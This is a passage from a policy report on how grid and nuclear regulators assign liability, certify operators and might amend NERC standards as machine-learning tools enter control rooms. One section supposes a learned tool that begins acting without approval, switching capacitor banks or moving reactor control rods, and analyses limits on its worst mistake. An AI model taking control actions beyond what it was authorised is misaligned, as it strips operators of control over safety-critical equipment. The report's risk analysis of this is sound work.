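FERC can also investigate a case itself, as it did after the 2011 blackout. It then calculates the penalty with its own Penalty Guidelines, which it modelled on the federal criminal sentencing guidelines. FERC said in its policy statement on the Penalty Guidelines that it would not apply them when reviewing NERC's penalties. The penalty for a mistake may therefore depend partly on who brings the case.

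The statutory maximum has been $1,584,648 per violation per day since January 2025, according to the eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*. Agencies normally raise these maximums every year, but the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told them in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had prevented the collection of the price data used for the adjustment.

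Because the maximum penalty applies per day, a long-running paperwork failure can in theory bring a larger penalty than a short operating failure. Exceeding an IROL for 40 minutes counts as one day of violation. A utility that ran a machine-learning tool for 90 days without the quality procedure that TOP-010 requires could face a penalty of up to about $143 million, although no regulator would plausibly ask for that much.

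### What the 2011 blackout cost

FERC and NERC pursued six organisations, and the last of them settled in May 2015.

| Organisation | Its part in the blackout | Settlement | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona Public Service | Lost the first line | July 2014 | $3.25 million |
| Imperial Irrigation District | Its transformers overloaded and tripped | August 2014 | $12 million |
| Southern California Edison | Owned the San Onofre scheme | October 2014 | $650,000 |
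| Western Area Power Administration | Ran part of the weaker network between the main routes | November 2014 | None |
| CAISO | Monitored Path 44 | November 2014 | $6 million |
| WECC | Reliability Coordinator | May 2015 | $16 million |

The figures for Edison and Western come from Energy Policy Update's *Feds settle on final 2011 Southwest blackout penalty* (2015), and the one for Arizona Public Service from NERC's *FERC Approves First Settlement in 2011 Southwest Blackout Case* (2014). Western is a federal agency, and three months before its settlement, a federal appeals court held in a case about a sister agency that section 215 does not allow fines against the federal government.

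The six settlements totaled $37.9 million, but most of the money stayed in the electricity industry. Imperial, CAISO and WECC agreed to pay $34 million. They paid $8 million of this in cash to the U.S. Treasury and NERC, and could spend the other $26 million on improvements beyond what the standards required. According to FERC (2015), the improvements under the earlier settlements included a large battery and a system for displaying real-time conditions. Imperial, CAISO and WECC neither admitted nor denied violating the standards.

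FERC found that Imperial had violated ten requirements, all concerning its operating plans, limits and longer-term studies. None of the violations was for its operator's failure to watch the contingency analysis. Because Imperial's limits were invalid, its operators were running the system in an unknown state regardless of what they monitored. By the same reasoning, a utility that let a machine-learning tool set its limits would be responsible for those limits as well as for how its operators used them.

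WECC's case is the most relevant to a company that relies on someone else's advice, because its operators had relied on Arizona Public Service's word that the line would soon be back. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2015), they also knew that the next failure would cause overloads in the networks of Imperial and Western, but alerted neither company. FERC and NERC counted this against WECC. WECC's policy was that no IROLs existed in normal conditions, but FERC and NERC treated its ignorance of the IROL on Imperial's transformers as a violation, because a coordinator has a duty to know its limits. They did not accept good-faith reliance on a neighbour as an excuse either.

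No published enforcement case appears to have involved a machine-learning tool. Regulators publish little about minor cases, so such a tool could have contributed to a small violation without outsiders knowing.

### Worked case: 40 minutes over a limit

Suppose that at 14:00 the city utility's conventional contingency analysis shows that if line B tripped, line A would carry 500 megawatts against a rating of 480. The utility has also bought a machine-learning tool that scores each reported overload by how likely it is to be real and serious. The tool rates this one harmless. The operator reads the score, agrees and does nothing.

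The 14:30 run gives the same result and score. At 14:32 the Reliability Coordinator calls to ask about the overload, and the operator shifts 80 megawatts of generation. By 14:40 line A would stay within its rating if B tripped. Line B never trips, and nobody loses power.

The utility probably complied with R13, which requires an assessment every half hour. The program solved at 14:00 and 14:30, which is enough if the run counts as the assessment. If the assessment is the operator's own evaluation, the operator did evaluate the result, and R13 doesn't penalise a wrong conclusion. On this second reading, the utility would risk a violation only if the operator had accepted the score without looking at the overload.

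**R14 (initiating the Operating Plan).** The utility probably violated this requirement, because the contingency analysis had identified the overload and nobody acted on it for 32 minutes. The utility could argue that its operator had judged the overload harmless, but R25 requires it to use its Reliability Coordinator's method for deciding what counts as exceeding a limit. If that method counts any flow above the rating, the utility cannot exempt overloads that a tool labels harmless. The utility would have a much better defence if its Operating Plan told operators to spend up to ten minutes checking whether a reported overload was real. An operator who started that check at 14:00 would have initiated the plan, but continuing it until 14:32 would still have broken the plan's ten-minute limit.

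If the limit is an IROL with a Tv of 30 minutes, the utility missed R12's deadline by ten minutes and committed a Severe violation. R12 has no exception for a utility that acted reasonably on the information it had.

**TOP-010 (the quality of analysis).** The operator used the tool's score to evaluate the contingency results, so the score was plausibly part of the assessment. If the utility's procedure set criteria for judging the tool and the tool met them, the utility complied even though this score was wrong. If the procedure never mentioned the tool, the violation began on the day operators started using it, perhaps months before this decision.

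The maximum penalty for violating both R14 and R12 for one day is about $3.2 million. The actual penalty would probably be far lower, since no customers lost power. In its penalty orders on Imperial, CAISO and WECC, FERC gave all three credit for cooperating, avoiding a trial-type hearing and having an effective compliance program. It also considered each organisation's earlier violations. A utility that found and reported the 40 minutes itself would therefore be in a better position than one that waited for an audit.

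### The same limit, with good advice refused

Now suppose the tool is right. Engineers have lowered line A's rating from 520 megawatts to 480 after an inspection. The tool uses the new rating, but nobody has updated the conventional network model. At 14:00 the tool warns that line A would be overloaded if B tripped. The operator checks the conventional analysis, which predicts a flow of 500 megawatts against the old rating of 520, and rejects the tool's advice. The error is found at 14:32, and the operator relieves the potential overload by 14:40.

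The operator checked the tool against a trusted method, as a good training course would recommend. The utility still violated R12 if the limit is an IROL. Compliance with R13 is now harder to defend, because an assessment has to reflect line ratings and this one used an old rating. R18 is also a problem because it requires the most limiting figure to be used where SOLs differ. Its wording isn't limited to differences between companies, so an auditor could apply it to two programs in one control room.

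Whether R14 applies depends on whether the tool is part of the utility's monitoring or assessment. If it is, the tool's warning identified the overload at 14:00, and the utility should have acted. If the tool is only an extra, the utility could argue that nobody had identified the overload until 14:32. The utility should decide the tool's status in writing before operators rely on it or refuse it. Otherwise, it may be tempted to call the tool part of the assessment when they rely on it and an extra when they refuse it.

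If a company ignores a logged warning that turns out to be right, the log is damaging evidence against it. RTO Insider reports a $1.25 million settlement between the utility Entergy and SERC, the Regional Entity for much of the south-east, which claimed that Entergy's staff had ignored several high-priority warnings. A company that installs a tool with many false alarms builds up a record of ignored warnings, some of which may prove correct.

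| An investigator's question | Useful evidence if the operator accepted bad advice | Useful evidence if the operator refused good advice |
|---|---|---|
| Was it reasonable to trust or doubt the tool? | Test results for overloads like this one, from before the event | The tool's record of false warnings in similar conditions |
| What did the operator check? | Time-stamped record of the displays opened before accepting | The contingency result that contradicted the tool |
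| Why did the operator decide as they did? | A log entry made at the time | A log entry or call recording giving the reason for refusing |
| What did the software do? | The model's version, inputs and score | The same, and the rating that each program used |
| What did the company do afterwards? | Replay of past scores to find other wrong ones | Comparison of ratings across all programs |

This evidence would not undo the R12 violation in either case, but it could reduce the penalty and help the utility contest the other alleged violations. Because the standard's retention periods differ, the utility could face an audit a year later with proof that it broke the limit but no records left to explain why. It should save all records connected with such an event as soon as someone notices the event.

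### The operator's own position

NERC's penalties apply to the company, but the company can retrain the operator, move them off the desk or dismiss them. NERC's certification program can also revoke the operator's certificate for serious misconduct, such as willful or repeated violations of the standards. An honest mistake about one overload should be far less serious than that. PER-003 gives an operator who supervises a trainee "ultimate responsibility", but this does not make the operator liable for NERC's penalties.

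How a utility disciplines operators will affect how they use the tool. If it punishes only those who refuse good advice, the safest course is to accept everything, and if it punishes only those who accept bad advice, operators will refuse anything unusual. A fairer test is whether the decision was reasonable given what the operator could see at 14:00. Operators can protect themselves by recording a short reason whenever they refuse a recommendation on a limit or accept one that contradicts another display.

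### Customers' claims and the supplier's contract

Customers who lose power may sue the utility in state court, whatever NERC does, but they often recover little. Many utilities' tariffs, the terms of service that regulators approve, exclude liability for interruptions caused by ordinary negligence. Several regional grid operators have similar protection in tariffs that FERC approves. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court held that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which protects it from most damages claims.

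Tariff limits on liability do not usually cover gross negligence. In 1981 New York's highest court upheld a jury's finding that Consolidated Edison had been grossly negligent in the 1977 blackout, and the company had to compensate a grocery business for its losses. Courts have not settled how this standard applies to a utility that relied on a machine-learning tool. A utility that kept using a model after its supplier warned of a fault would probably run a much greater risk of being found grossly negligent than one whose model had a fault nobody knew about.

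The utility can try to recover its losses from the supplier, but software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses, such as customers' claims. They may also define the output as advisory and make the customer responsible for decisions. If the city utility pays $400,000 a year and its violation costs $2 million, a cap of one year's fees would let it recover at most a fifth of the cost. An indemnity, a promise to cover penalties, is limited by the cap and by what the supplier can pay. It may also be unenforceable if the utility broke the rules deliberately.

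For most utilities, the supplier's help after an incident will be worth more than the indemnity. The contract should require the supplier to keep each version of the model, hand over the inputs and outputs for an event, answer investigators' questions, and tell every customer about any fault that one customer finds.

### Does the present rule settle the question?

NERC's November 2024 white paper on artificial intelligence raised but did not answer the question of how to allocate the risk when an AI tool contributes to a bad outcome. One view is that no new answer is needed, because the registered entity already bears the risk. The utility chose the tool and can refuse to buy from a supplier that offers poor terms. It knows its own network, can test the tool's advice and can switch the tool off. Control rooms have worked this way with ordinary software for decades. The alarm program that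 froze in 2003 was a General Electric product, and the Task Force held FirstEnergy responsible for failing to notice that it had frozen.

The other view is that the rule gives suppliers too little reason to prevent failures. Suppose a supplier sells its tool to 40 utilities for $400,000 a year each and caps its liability at one year's fee. Extra testing would cost $2 million a year and reduce the yearly chance that the tool contributes to a major blackout from 5% to 1%. If such a blackout costs the public $100 million, the testing prevents an expected $4 million of damage a year, twice its cost, but reduces the supplier's expected liability by only $16,000 a year.

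The utilities also have too little incentive to pay for the testing in this example. If the utility at fault would pay $5 million in penalties and its tariff blocked most other claims, the testing would save the 40 utilities a combined $200,000 a year in expectation, a tenth of its cost. Some organizations have no shareholders to bear a penalty. Imperial is publicly owned, and WECC gets its money from the companies that supply customers.

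The supplier's reputation matters more than its contracts. If it lost half its customers for five years after a blackout, its revenue would fall by $40 million, so reducing the chance of that loss by four percentage points would be worth about $1.6 million a year. This nearly pays for the testing, but only if customers find out that the tool was at fault. They may not find out from a settlement in which the utility neither admits nor denies a violation.

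The first view is right about who answers to NERC, and a utility should plan on that basis. The second is more convincing on prevention, particularly for small utilities that can't test a model well or negotiate a better contract. These utilities could improve their position without a change in the law by buying jointly and telling one another when a tool gives bad advice. A fault that one utility might see once in ten years would appear about four times a year across 40 utilities using the same model.

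## How Europe certifies grid operators and the United States licenses reactor operators

A NERC certificate is valid at any company for the type of operating position it covers, so the exam cannot test operators on the software in a particular control room. European grid companies examine their own operators, and the United States licenses each reactor operator for a named plant, so both systems can test people on the tools they will use.

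### Europe: each company certifies its own operators

In European law, a transmission system operator (TSO) is a company, such as Red Eléctrica in Spain or RTE in France, that runs a high-voltage network, whereas NERC uses "System Operator" for a person. Articles 58 to 63 of *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) require each TSO to train its control-room staff and then certify them itself.

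The training programme must cover the network's equipment, its operation in every state (including restoration after a blackout), power engineering, market rules and "use of the on-the-job systems and processes". It must also teach behavioural skills, especially stress management and how people act in critical situations. Trainees work at the desk under an experienced operator and practise offline in an environment that simulates the control room. The simulated network must include enough of the neighbouring networks to reproduce problems that cross a border.

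A representative nominated by the TSO then certifies the trainee after a formal assessment. This can be an oral exam, a written exam, a practical test or a combination, so a TSO could comply with an oral exam alone and never assess the trainee in the simulator. An operator may not work unsupervised in the control room without a certificate. A certificate lasts at most five years, but the TSO can extend it using criteria it sets itself.

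Each TSO decides whether its own candidates are good enough, even when it is short of night-shift staff. National regulators can ask for the examination records and the details of the programme, but they do not set or mark the exam. These articles contain no procedure for revoking a certificate or penalising an operator.

Because the company writes the exam, it can include questions about its own tools. If the city utility were a TSO, its training would have to cover the voltage forecaster as one of the systems operators use on the job. A TSO must also review its training programmes at least once a year or after significant system changes, and update them with a particular focus on "new technologies". That phrase appears beside generation patterns and market evolution, so the drafters may have had batteries and solar plants in mind more than control-room software.

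The regulation separately requires balancing staff to be trained in the company's systems, the market and the network codes, but its certification article covers only employees "in charge of real-time operation of the transmission system". A transmission system operator could therefore argue that someone who only balances generation and load needs no certificate, whereas NERC requires one for that job.

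### Training with the neighbours

Neighbouring TSOs use English as their common language unless they agree on another, and each must train its operators to speak the common language well enough. Neighbours must regularly train together on the actions they would coordinate in each system state, and every TSO must take part in a session on cross-border problems at least once a year. Operators must also exchange experience with operators at neighbouring TSOs, including through visits.

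PER-005 imposes no comparable duty, although American companies do practise together in restoration drills under EOP-006. The yearly session would be a good place to show neighbours how a new closed-loop tool behaves, since its actions will also change the flows on their lines.

TSOs also receive advice from regional coordination centres, which study several countries' networks together. A TSO decides whether to follow a centre's recommendations and remains responsible for the security of its own area. The staff who give the advice have their own training and certification process, set out in the *RCC Training and Certification of Staff Methodology* (2022) from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. A TSO using an advisory tool would have the same responsibility, but no one would have certified the tool.

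### What the Iberian inquiry found about operators' tools

Continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, set up a 49-member expert panel, which published its final report on 20 March 2026. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, it was the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and the first of its kind.

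The voltage rose too high, and generators in southern Spain began disconnecting at 12:32:57. Each loss raised the voltage further, which disconnected more generators. Within 24 seconds, all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had opened. Automatic load shedding operated but could not stop the collapse, because it is designed for a shortage of power. Cutting off customers reduces the flow on the lines, which tends to raise voltage.

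The panel's findings on operators' tools mainly concern shunt reactors, which lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. Spanish operators connect and disconnect them by hand. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing for the media, reports that about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in service at 12:32. Operators could not connect the rest in time because manual switching takes time. They had disconnected reactors earlier because voltage fell during a series of oscillations, and the measures that damped the oscillations then raised the voltage again.

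The panel named several other causes. Many renewable generators did not respond to voltage changes, and some conventional plants did not absorb the reactive power that the rules required. Automatic switching of reactors might have given operators more time, but the briefing does not claim that it would have prevented the blackout. This switching does not require machine learning, since a relay can connect a reactor when voltage passes a fixed threshold.

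A machine-learning advisory tool would have had more opportunity to help before 12:32. Voltage had been varying significantly since 10:30, and a tool might have warned that damping the oscillations would leave too few shunt reactors connected. However, European records contained no such cascade to train it on.

The briefing groups the recommendations under five headings: voltage control, oscillations, disconnections, defence plans and restoration. They include better monitoring and detection of oscillations, and the trade publication Digital Substation reports that the panel wants automatic oscillation detection and more sensors that measure phase angle. In its summary, the panel also calls for stronger operational practices, which could include training, but operator training does not have its own heading.

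### A federal licence for one plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses two grades of reactor operator. An operator may manipulate the controls, and a senior operator may also direct other operators. The rules are in Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* reproduces as it stood in July 2026.

An applicant for a U.S. reactor operator license needs their employer to certify that the plant needs them and that they have completed its training. A physician must examine them. They must also have performed at least five significant control manipulations, on the reactor or on a simulator that models that plant.

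The written exam samples from 14 topics, plus seven more for senior operators. One of the 14 covers control and safety systems, including their failure modes and their "automatic and manual features". The operating test consists of a walkthrough of the plant and a session, normally in a simulator. The plant may write both tests and grade the written one, but the NRC must approve both tests first. Someone who fails can reapply after two months, or six months after a second failure and two years after each later one.

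The licence covers one facility and the controls listed on it. It expires after six years, or sooner if the operator leaves the company. An operator who moves to another plant needs a new licence, although the NRC may waive the exams for someone with extensive recent experience at a comparable plant.

To keep a licence active, a US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to the controls. Operators also follow a continuous requalification programme, with an operating test every year and a written exam in each cycle of up to 24 months. They need a medical examination every two years and are subject to drug and alcohol testing.

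The NRC's requalification list contains 27 manoeuvres and faults. Operators must practise 12 of them every year and the rest every two years. The two-year group includes "malfunction of an automatic control system that affects reactivity" (reactivity is a measure of whether the chain reaction is speeding up or slowing down). A plant can replace the list with an NRC-approved programme based on an analysis of its own operators' jobs.

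If reactor operator applicants use a simulator for their five manipulations, it must replicate the plant's most recent load of fuel, and the company must correct any discrepancies that testing reveals. PER-005's simulation rule for grid operators is much looser.

An operator who breaks the rules can lose the licence, and the Commission can also go to court for a civil penalty. Willful violations can be crimes.

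### Who may manipulate the controls, and how many people must be there

Under the NRC's section 50.54(i), a condition of the plant's licence, the company may let only licensed operators and senior operators manipulate the controls. Part 55 defines controls narrowly, as mechanisms that directly affect the reactor's reactivity or power level. Trainees may also manipulate them, but only under the direction and in the presence of a licensed operator.

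Another condition, 50.54(m), sets the minimum number of licensed people on shift. It grew out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, according to the NRC's *Issue 175*. NRC criteria issued in 1980 required a senior operator in the control room at all times except in cold shutdown. Each site therefore needed at least two senior operators, so that the shift supervisor could move around. The NRC made minimum crews a binding rule in July 1983.

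The minimum crew size does not fall when a plant automates part of the work. A company that wants a smaller crew has to ask for an exemption. *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (Persensky, Szabo and colleagues, 2005) explains how NRC staff should judge these requests.

### Part 53: fitting the crew to the design

The NRC finished Part 53, a new framework for advanced reactors, in March 2026, more than a year before its legal deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). The framework took effect on 29 April, and its use is optional (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*). Under the older framework, a small or multi-reactor plant needed an exemption to run with fewer operators, but Part 53 lets applicants base staffing on analysis (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

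The applicant must state how it assigns each safety function to human action, automation, or the plant's active, passive or inherent safety features. It then writes a staffing plan, which the NRC approves along with the plant's licence. The eCFR text of the rule defines automation as "a device or system that accomplishes (partially or fully) a function or task", which covers both a thermostat and a neural network.

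Some reactor designs qualify as "self-reliant-mitigation" facilities, meaning the plant can deal with accidents without human help. eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* lists five criteria. The design must meet its safety limits without relying on human action, and the risk assessment and the assignment of functions must each confirm this. The plant must rely on features that credible human errors cannot disable and that need no manual operation when equipment fails. The accident analysis must not identify any important human action as a further layer of protection.

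Even these plants must have staffing plans that provide for continuous monitoring of fuelled reactors and an unbroken line of responsibility. Their operators hold a general licence, which the rule grants to anyone whose job may involve the controls, as long as they observe its conditions. The company trains and examines them under an NRC-approved programme, and the NRC can suspend an individual's licence, according to the copy of the rule at CustomsMobile. An earlier draft by NRC staff would have used "certified operators" whom the Commission did not license.

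Part 53 also covers load following, in which a plant changes its output automatically in response to an outside signal. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* permits this if a licensed operator, an automated control system or a suitably conservative protection system can immediately refuse a demand that could challenge safe operation. So a machine-learning balancing tool at a grid control center could send a reactor a request to drop from 300 megawatts to 150, and another program could accept or refuse it, with no person deciding at either end.

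The NRC's work on AI has been less specific. In September 2024, it and the British and Canadian regulators published a paper on developing AI systems for nuclear use. The paper is guidance, so it does not change who may manipulate a reactor's controls.

More changes may come soon. According to the NRC, an executive order of 23 May 2025 directed it to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final rules within 18 months, by late November 2026. The Health Physics Society (HPS, 2026) listed a proposed rule on microreactors as scheduled for March 2026.

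### The three systems side by side

| | NERC certificate | European TSO certificate | U.S. reactor licence under Part 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines | NERC, with the same exams for every company | The operator's own employer | The NRC, or the plant with tests that the NRC approves |
| Is the credential site-specific? | No, it covers types of desk | In practice yes, as the TSO certifies people for its own tasks | Yes, it names the plant and the controls |
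| Can the person be sanctioned? | NERC can revoke the certificate, but fines fall on the company | The training articles contain no sanctions | Yes, by losing the licence, a civil penalty or prosecution |
| How simulators are used | Simulation hours for renewal; simulated emergency training only at companies that meet the IROL criteria | Required in training, optional in the assessment | For the licence test and every year afterwards, on a model of the plant |
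| Automation | PER-003 does not mention it | Not mentioned, though training must keep up with "new technologies" | Operators study automatic features and practise their failure |

Under Part 53, a self-reliant plant would differ from the last column mainly in that its operators would not apply for individual licences and the company would run their exams.

### If a learned tool took over a control action

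A learned tool that begins to act without approval might switch capacitor banks on the grid or move the control rods at a reactor to adjust power.

PER-003 would not prevent this at a desk with a certified operator, and the European articles probably would not either. The articles allow only "an individual" to be certified, so the tool could not hold a certificate, but they do not require a certified person to perform each switching action. The TSO would have to update its training and could choose to reassess its operators. If it did this well, it would know more about its operators' ability to supervise the tool than a NERC certificate could show. A TSO that did it badly would probably face questions only if its regulator asked for the records.

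For existing reactors, the answer depends first on whether software counts as "anyone" under 50.54(i). The word most naturally means a person, and the NRC's training list includes the failure of automatic systems that affect reactivity, so the rule cannot be a general ban on automatic control. The tool would still change the plant's design, and the company would have to show that the change met the NRC's separate rules for plant modifications. The minimum crew would stay the same.

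Retraining the rod controller would also be a problem, because the simulator has to respond as the plant would. If the supplier retrained the controller every month, the company would have to update and check the simulator every month too. A controller that stays fixed between refuellings would suit the licensing system far better.

Part 53 gives a learned tool the clearest route to approval because the applicant can openly assign the function to automation. The hardest criterion to meet would be the one on human error at a self-reliant plant. Retraining a model on mislabelled data is a human error, and the plant's safety features must survive credible errors. The applicant would probably have to show that the reactor stays safe whatever the tool does, for example because the fuel's own physics slows the reaction as it heats up. The tool would then affect how well the plant follows demand,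 but not its safety. Licensed operators would still need to be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they work, a requirement the eCFR lists for both classes of plant.

### What could carry over to the grid

Any control room would benefit from a written record of whether a person, a fixed rule or a learned tool performs each action and how quickly the action has to happen. In Spain, such a record could have shown that voltage control depended partly on manual switching that was too slow for a fast voltage rise.

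The nuclear rules on practice would also be fairly easy to apply to the grid. A utility that runs practice shifts without its switching adviser could set a quarterly minimum for them and train operators on a fixed cycle for the failure of each closed-loop tool. The load-following rule also suggests using a separate program with fixed limits that can reject a machine-learning tool's command before it reaches the equipment.

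A credential tied to one design is harder to apply to grid operation. A reactor's fuel arrangement stays largely the same between refuellings, so an exam on a matching simulator remains relevant for a year or more. A grid changes whenever a line goes out for maintenance, and many of its problems start in another company's network. The European certificate may be a more realistic model because the grid company can examine people on its own network and software without assuming that either stays fixed. It would need an outside check, though, because the company grades its own candidates.

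The idea of a plant that stays safe without human action is even more specific to reactors. Operators can shut a reactor down and, if its design allows, leave it to cool by itself, but shutting down a grid causes the blackout that its operators are trying to prevent.

A utility can still apply the idea to a single tool by asking whether the network would survive the tool's worst possible mistake. Suppose voltage is at 101% of normal with all eight capacitor banks switched in, the lower limit is 95%, and each bank adds about one percentage point. A tool that wrongly disconnected all eight would bring voltage down to about 93%. If the utility let the tool control only five banks and kept the other three for the operator, the tool's worst mistake would leave voltage at about 96%. The utility would have to repeat the calculation for heavier demand and for the loss of a line, and on some days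 it might be safe to let the tool control only two banks.

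## Changing the standards to deal with machine learning

A utility can limit how many capacitor banks a learned tool may control, but requiring every utility to set a limit would take a change to NERC's standards. Those standards mostly set a result and leave the choice of equipment to the company. Companies can therefore adopt learned tools without waiting for an amendment, but the standards include no test of whether a particular tool is fit for the job.

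### Why the standards avoid naming equipment

A rule that depends on a particular technology can become outdated, as happened with NERC's cyber-security standards, the CIP series. The older versions assumed that a program ran on a particular server inside a guarded network perimeter. Under virtualization, one physical machine runs several simulated computers, so a program is no longer tied to one server. To accommodate this, NERC had to revise 11 standards and 18 definitions and add four new definitions. A rule written around today's neural networks could become outdated in the same way.

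Neutral wording also suits companies of very different sizes. The same sentence in TOP-001 covers a large grid operator that builds its own contingency analysis and a small city that relies on its Reliability Coordinator's.

The case against neutral wording is that it relies on tools failing visibly and on companies writing good criteria for themselves under TOP-010. Surrogate models do not fail visibly. NERC also has no count of the learned tools in use, so it would have trouble telling whether one company's problem with a tool was part of a pattern.

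A standard can set strict performance requirements without specifying the equipment. For example, a rule to miss no more than 1% of overloads could apply equally to a neural network, an older approximate screening program or an engineer's hand calculations. Choosing the limit is difficult because 1% might be too strict for a tool that runs between full analyses and too lax for one that replaces them.

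### How a standard changes

Anyone can propose a change by sending NERC a Standard Authorization Request. According to NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a white paper on reforming the process, a request for a new or substantially revised standard should include a technical justification that covers costs and benefits. The Standards Committee, which represents the industry's different interests, can accept the request, return it for more work, reject it or delay it. An accepted request goes out for 30 days of comment. A drafting team then revises the request and asks the committee for permission to start drafting the standard.

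The team posts its drafts for comment and ballot. Voters belong to ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, large and small electricity users, and government bodies. Software suppliers have no segment of their own, but they can comment. A draft needs two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass. NERC's Board then adopts the standard, and NERC files it with FERC and the Canadian authorities.

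A standard may need several ballots to pass. MOD-026-2, which covers checking generator models, came from Project 2020-06. It received 26.05% approval in a ballot that ended in January 2023 and 43.85% that July, according to Texas RE. FERC approved it in February 2026.

FERC can start the process itself by ordering NERC to submit a new or modified standard, and it can set a deadline. NERC's Board also has special powers to finish a standard when the ballot process fails to produce one. It first used them in 2024, once for rules on how solar, wind and battery plants ride through disturbances and once for rules on generators in cold weather. Since late 2023 the Board has also been able to order a new project on its own initiative.

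### The reform of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the Board set up a task force to speed up the standards process. Membership of the body that votes on standards had fallen by 15% between 2017 and 2024, and an earlier round of changes in 2023 had saved only a modest amount of time. One option in the task force's white paper was to drop the industry ballot and invite public comments instead, as FERC does for its own rules. The task force acknowledged that NERC would then know less about how much support a standard had, which could lead to challenges later.

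The Board accepted the final recommendations in February 2026. *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a ranking of proposed projects every six months, pools of experts, a simpler ballot and faster routes for urgent projects. Texas RE (2026) lists the formal comment period on the new rules as 26 August to 26 October, with a ballot in the last ten days. Changes to the manual that governs standards need a two-thirds vote, then approval from the Board and FERC.

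The reform may not help a proposal on learned tools much. Twice a year, that proposal would compete with others on data centers and extreme weather, whose supporters can cite large, documented disturbances. Learned tools have no comparable public record of harm. A fast route would help only if FERC or the Board had already decided that the matter was urgent.

### Two measures of pace

The virtualization changes began as Project 2016-02. An agenda from NPCC (2023), the Regional Entity for the north-east, lists the project as still open for comment and ballot until 16 November 2023. NERC filed the standards with FERC in July 2024, and FERC approved them in March 2026.

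FERC's main concern was the phrase "per system capability," which NERC proposed to substitute for "where technically feasible" in nine requirements and add to six more. Some equipment cannot meet certain CIP requirements, and under the old wording a company had to apply for an exception. The new wording would let the company decide for itself that its equipment could not comply and choose its own alternative protection.

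Companies liked the change. MISO described the existing process as lengthy and burdensome, and NERC expected the number of exceptions to stay stable. But FERC (2026) found that it and NERC would learn how many exceptions companies were using, and why, only through audits. It approved the standards but ordered NERC to write clear criteria for using the exception, require companies to report each use, and send FERC an anonymised annual summary. It let NERC do this through its rules, guidance or the standards themselves.

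Machine-learning tools raise much the same problem, because companies already decide for themselves whether a tool is good enough and need not report that they use one. FERC's remedy of requiring reports would also work well for these tools, because NERC would not have to decide in advance which technology is acceptable.

The rules on computational loads, such as data centers and cryptocurrency mines, moved much faster.

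| Step | Virtualization | Computational loads |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the standards begins | 2016 | May 2026, when the Standards Committee authorised drafting |
| NERC files with FERC | July 2024 | November 2026 |
| FERC approves | March 2026 | Pending at the start of December 2026 |
| Companies must comply | Probably 1 July 2028, or earlier by choice | Depends on FERC's order |

On 16 July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to file these standards by 31 December (FERC, 2026). The drafts in *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) include three new standards, covering studies and modelling data, operational data and communications, and protection, and revisions to two existing ones. Companies had 30 days to comment, although POWER had reported a plan for 45. The package had passed its final ballot by 15 October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and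 Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). As drafted, it would apply to loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC filed its proposal in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

Drafting and balloting took about six months for large loads, against roughly eight years for virtualization. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a NERC task force had been studying large loads since August 2024, NERC had already published two white papers, and the virtualization package was larger. Still, the deadline clearly mattered, and FERC set it because NERC could show repeated disturbances. A proposal on machine-learning tools would have neither the groundwork nor the deadline, so the virtualization timetable is probably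 the better guide.

### What NERC, FERC and industry have proposed so far

NERC has mostly described artificial intelligence as an opportunity. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which NERC sent to the Department of Energy in April 2024, lists possible uses such as voltage control, state estimation and restoration. NERC called the list preliminary. Its sources included a 2016 slide presentation and some AI-generated material, so it is weak evidence of what the tools can do. NERC promised to monitor the risks but did not propose a standard.

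In the same comments, NERC wrote that these tools could let less experienced operators do a senior operator's tasks, which would ease staff shortages. But an inexperienced operator is less likely to notice bad advice, so this use would make verification under PER-005 more important. NERC also suggested that it and the Regional Entities could use artificial intelligence to look for possible violations and have their staff review whatever it flagged.

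NERC's November 2024 white paper addressed the operator's role more directly, but only as guidance. FERC's July 2026 order treats data centers that run AI as customers whose demand can disturb the grid, and does not deal with AI tools in control rooms. The industry group SAFERai.power is working on shared assessment methods that companies could use with or without a new standard.

There appears to be no public authorization request for a standard on machine-learning tools. NERC accepts requests all year, so the city utility could submit one now.

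### Five options, with draft wording

The wording below is illustrative, and NERC has not proposed any of it.

**Define a learned tool in the Glossary.**

> Learned Tool: Software that derives its output from a model fitted to historical or simulated data, and that informs a System Operator's real-time decisions or sends commands to BES equipment.

This definition leaves out the state estimator, which estimates the network's current state from current readings. It would include load-forecasting programs that utilities have used for decades, and their owners would probably object. A definition imposes no duty by itself, so NERC would need one only if a requirement used the term.

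**Add model-quality terms to TOP-010.**

> If an analysis method can return a result without solving the power-flow equations, the entity's criteria shall include the largest share of limit exceedances the method may miss for each outage the entity identifies as significant, and the longest time allowed between comparisons with a power-flow solution.

This wording covers a surrogate without mentioning machine learning, so it does not need the Glossary definition. It would stop a company from checking only that the program returned an answer. IRO-018 would need the same text for Reliability Coordinators. The wording would not cover alarm rankers or the tools that Balancing Authorities use to divide generation among plants.

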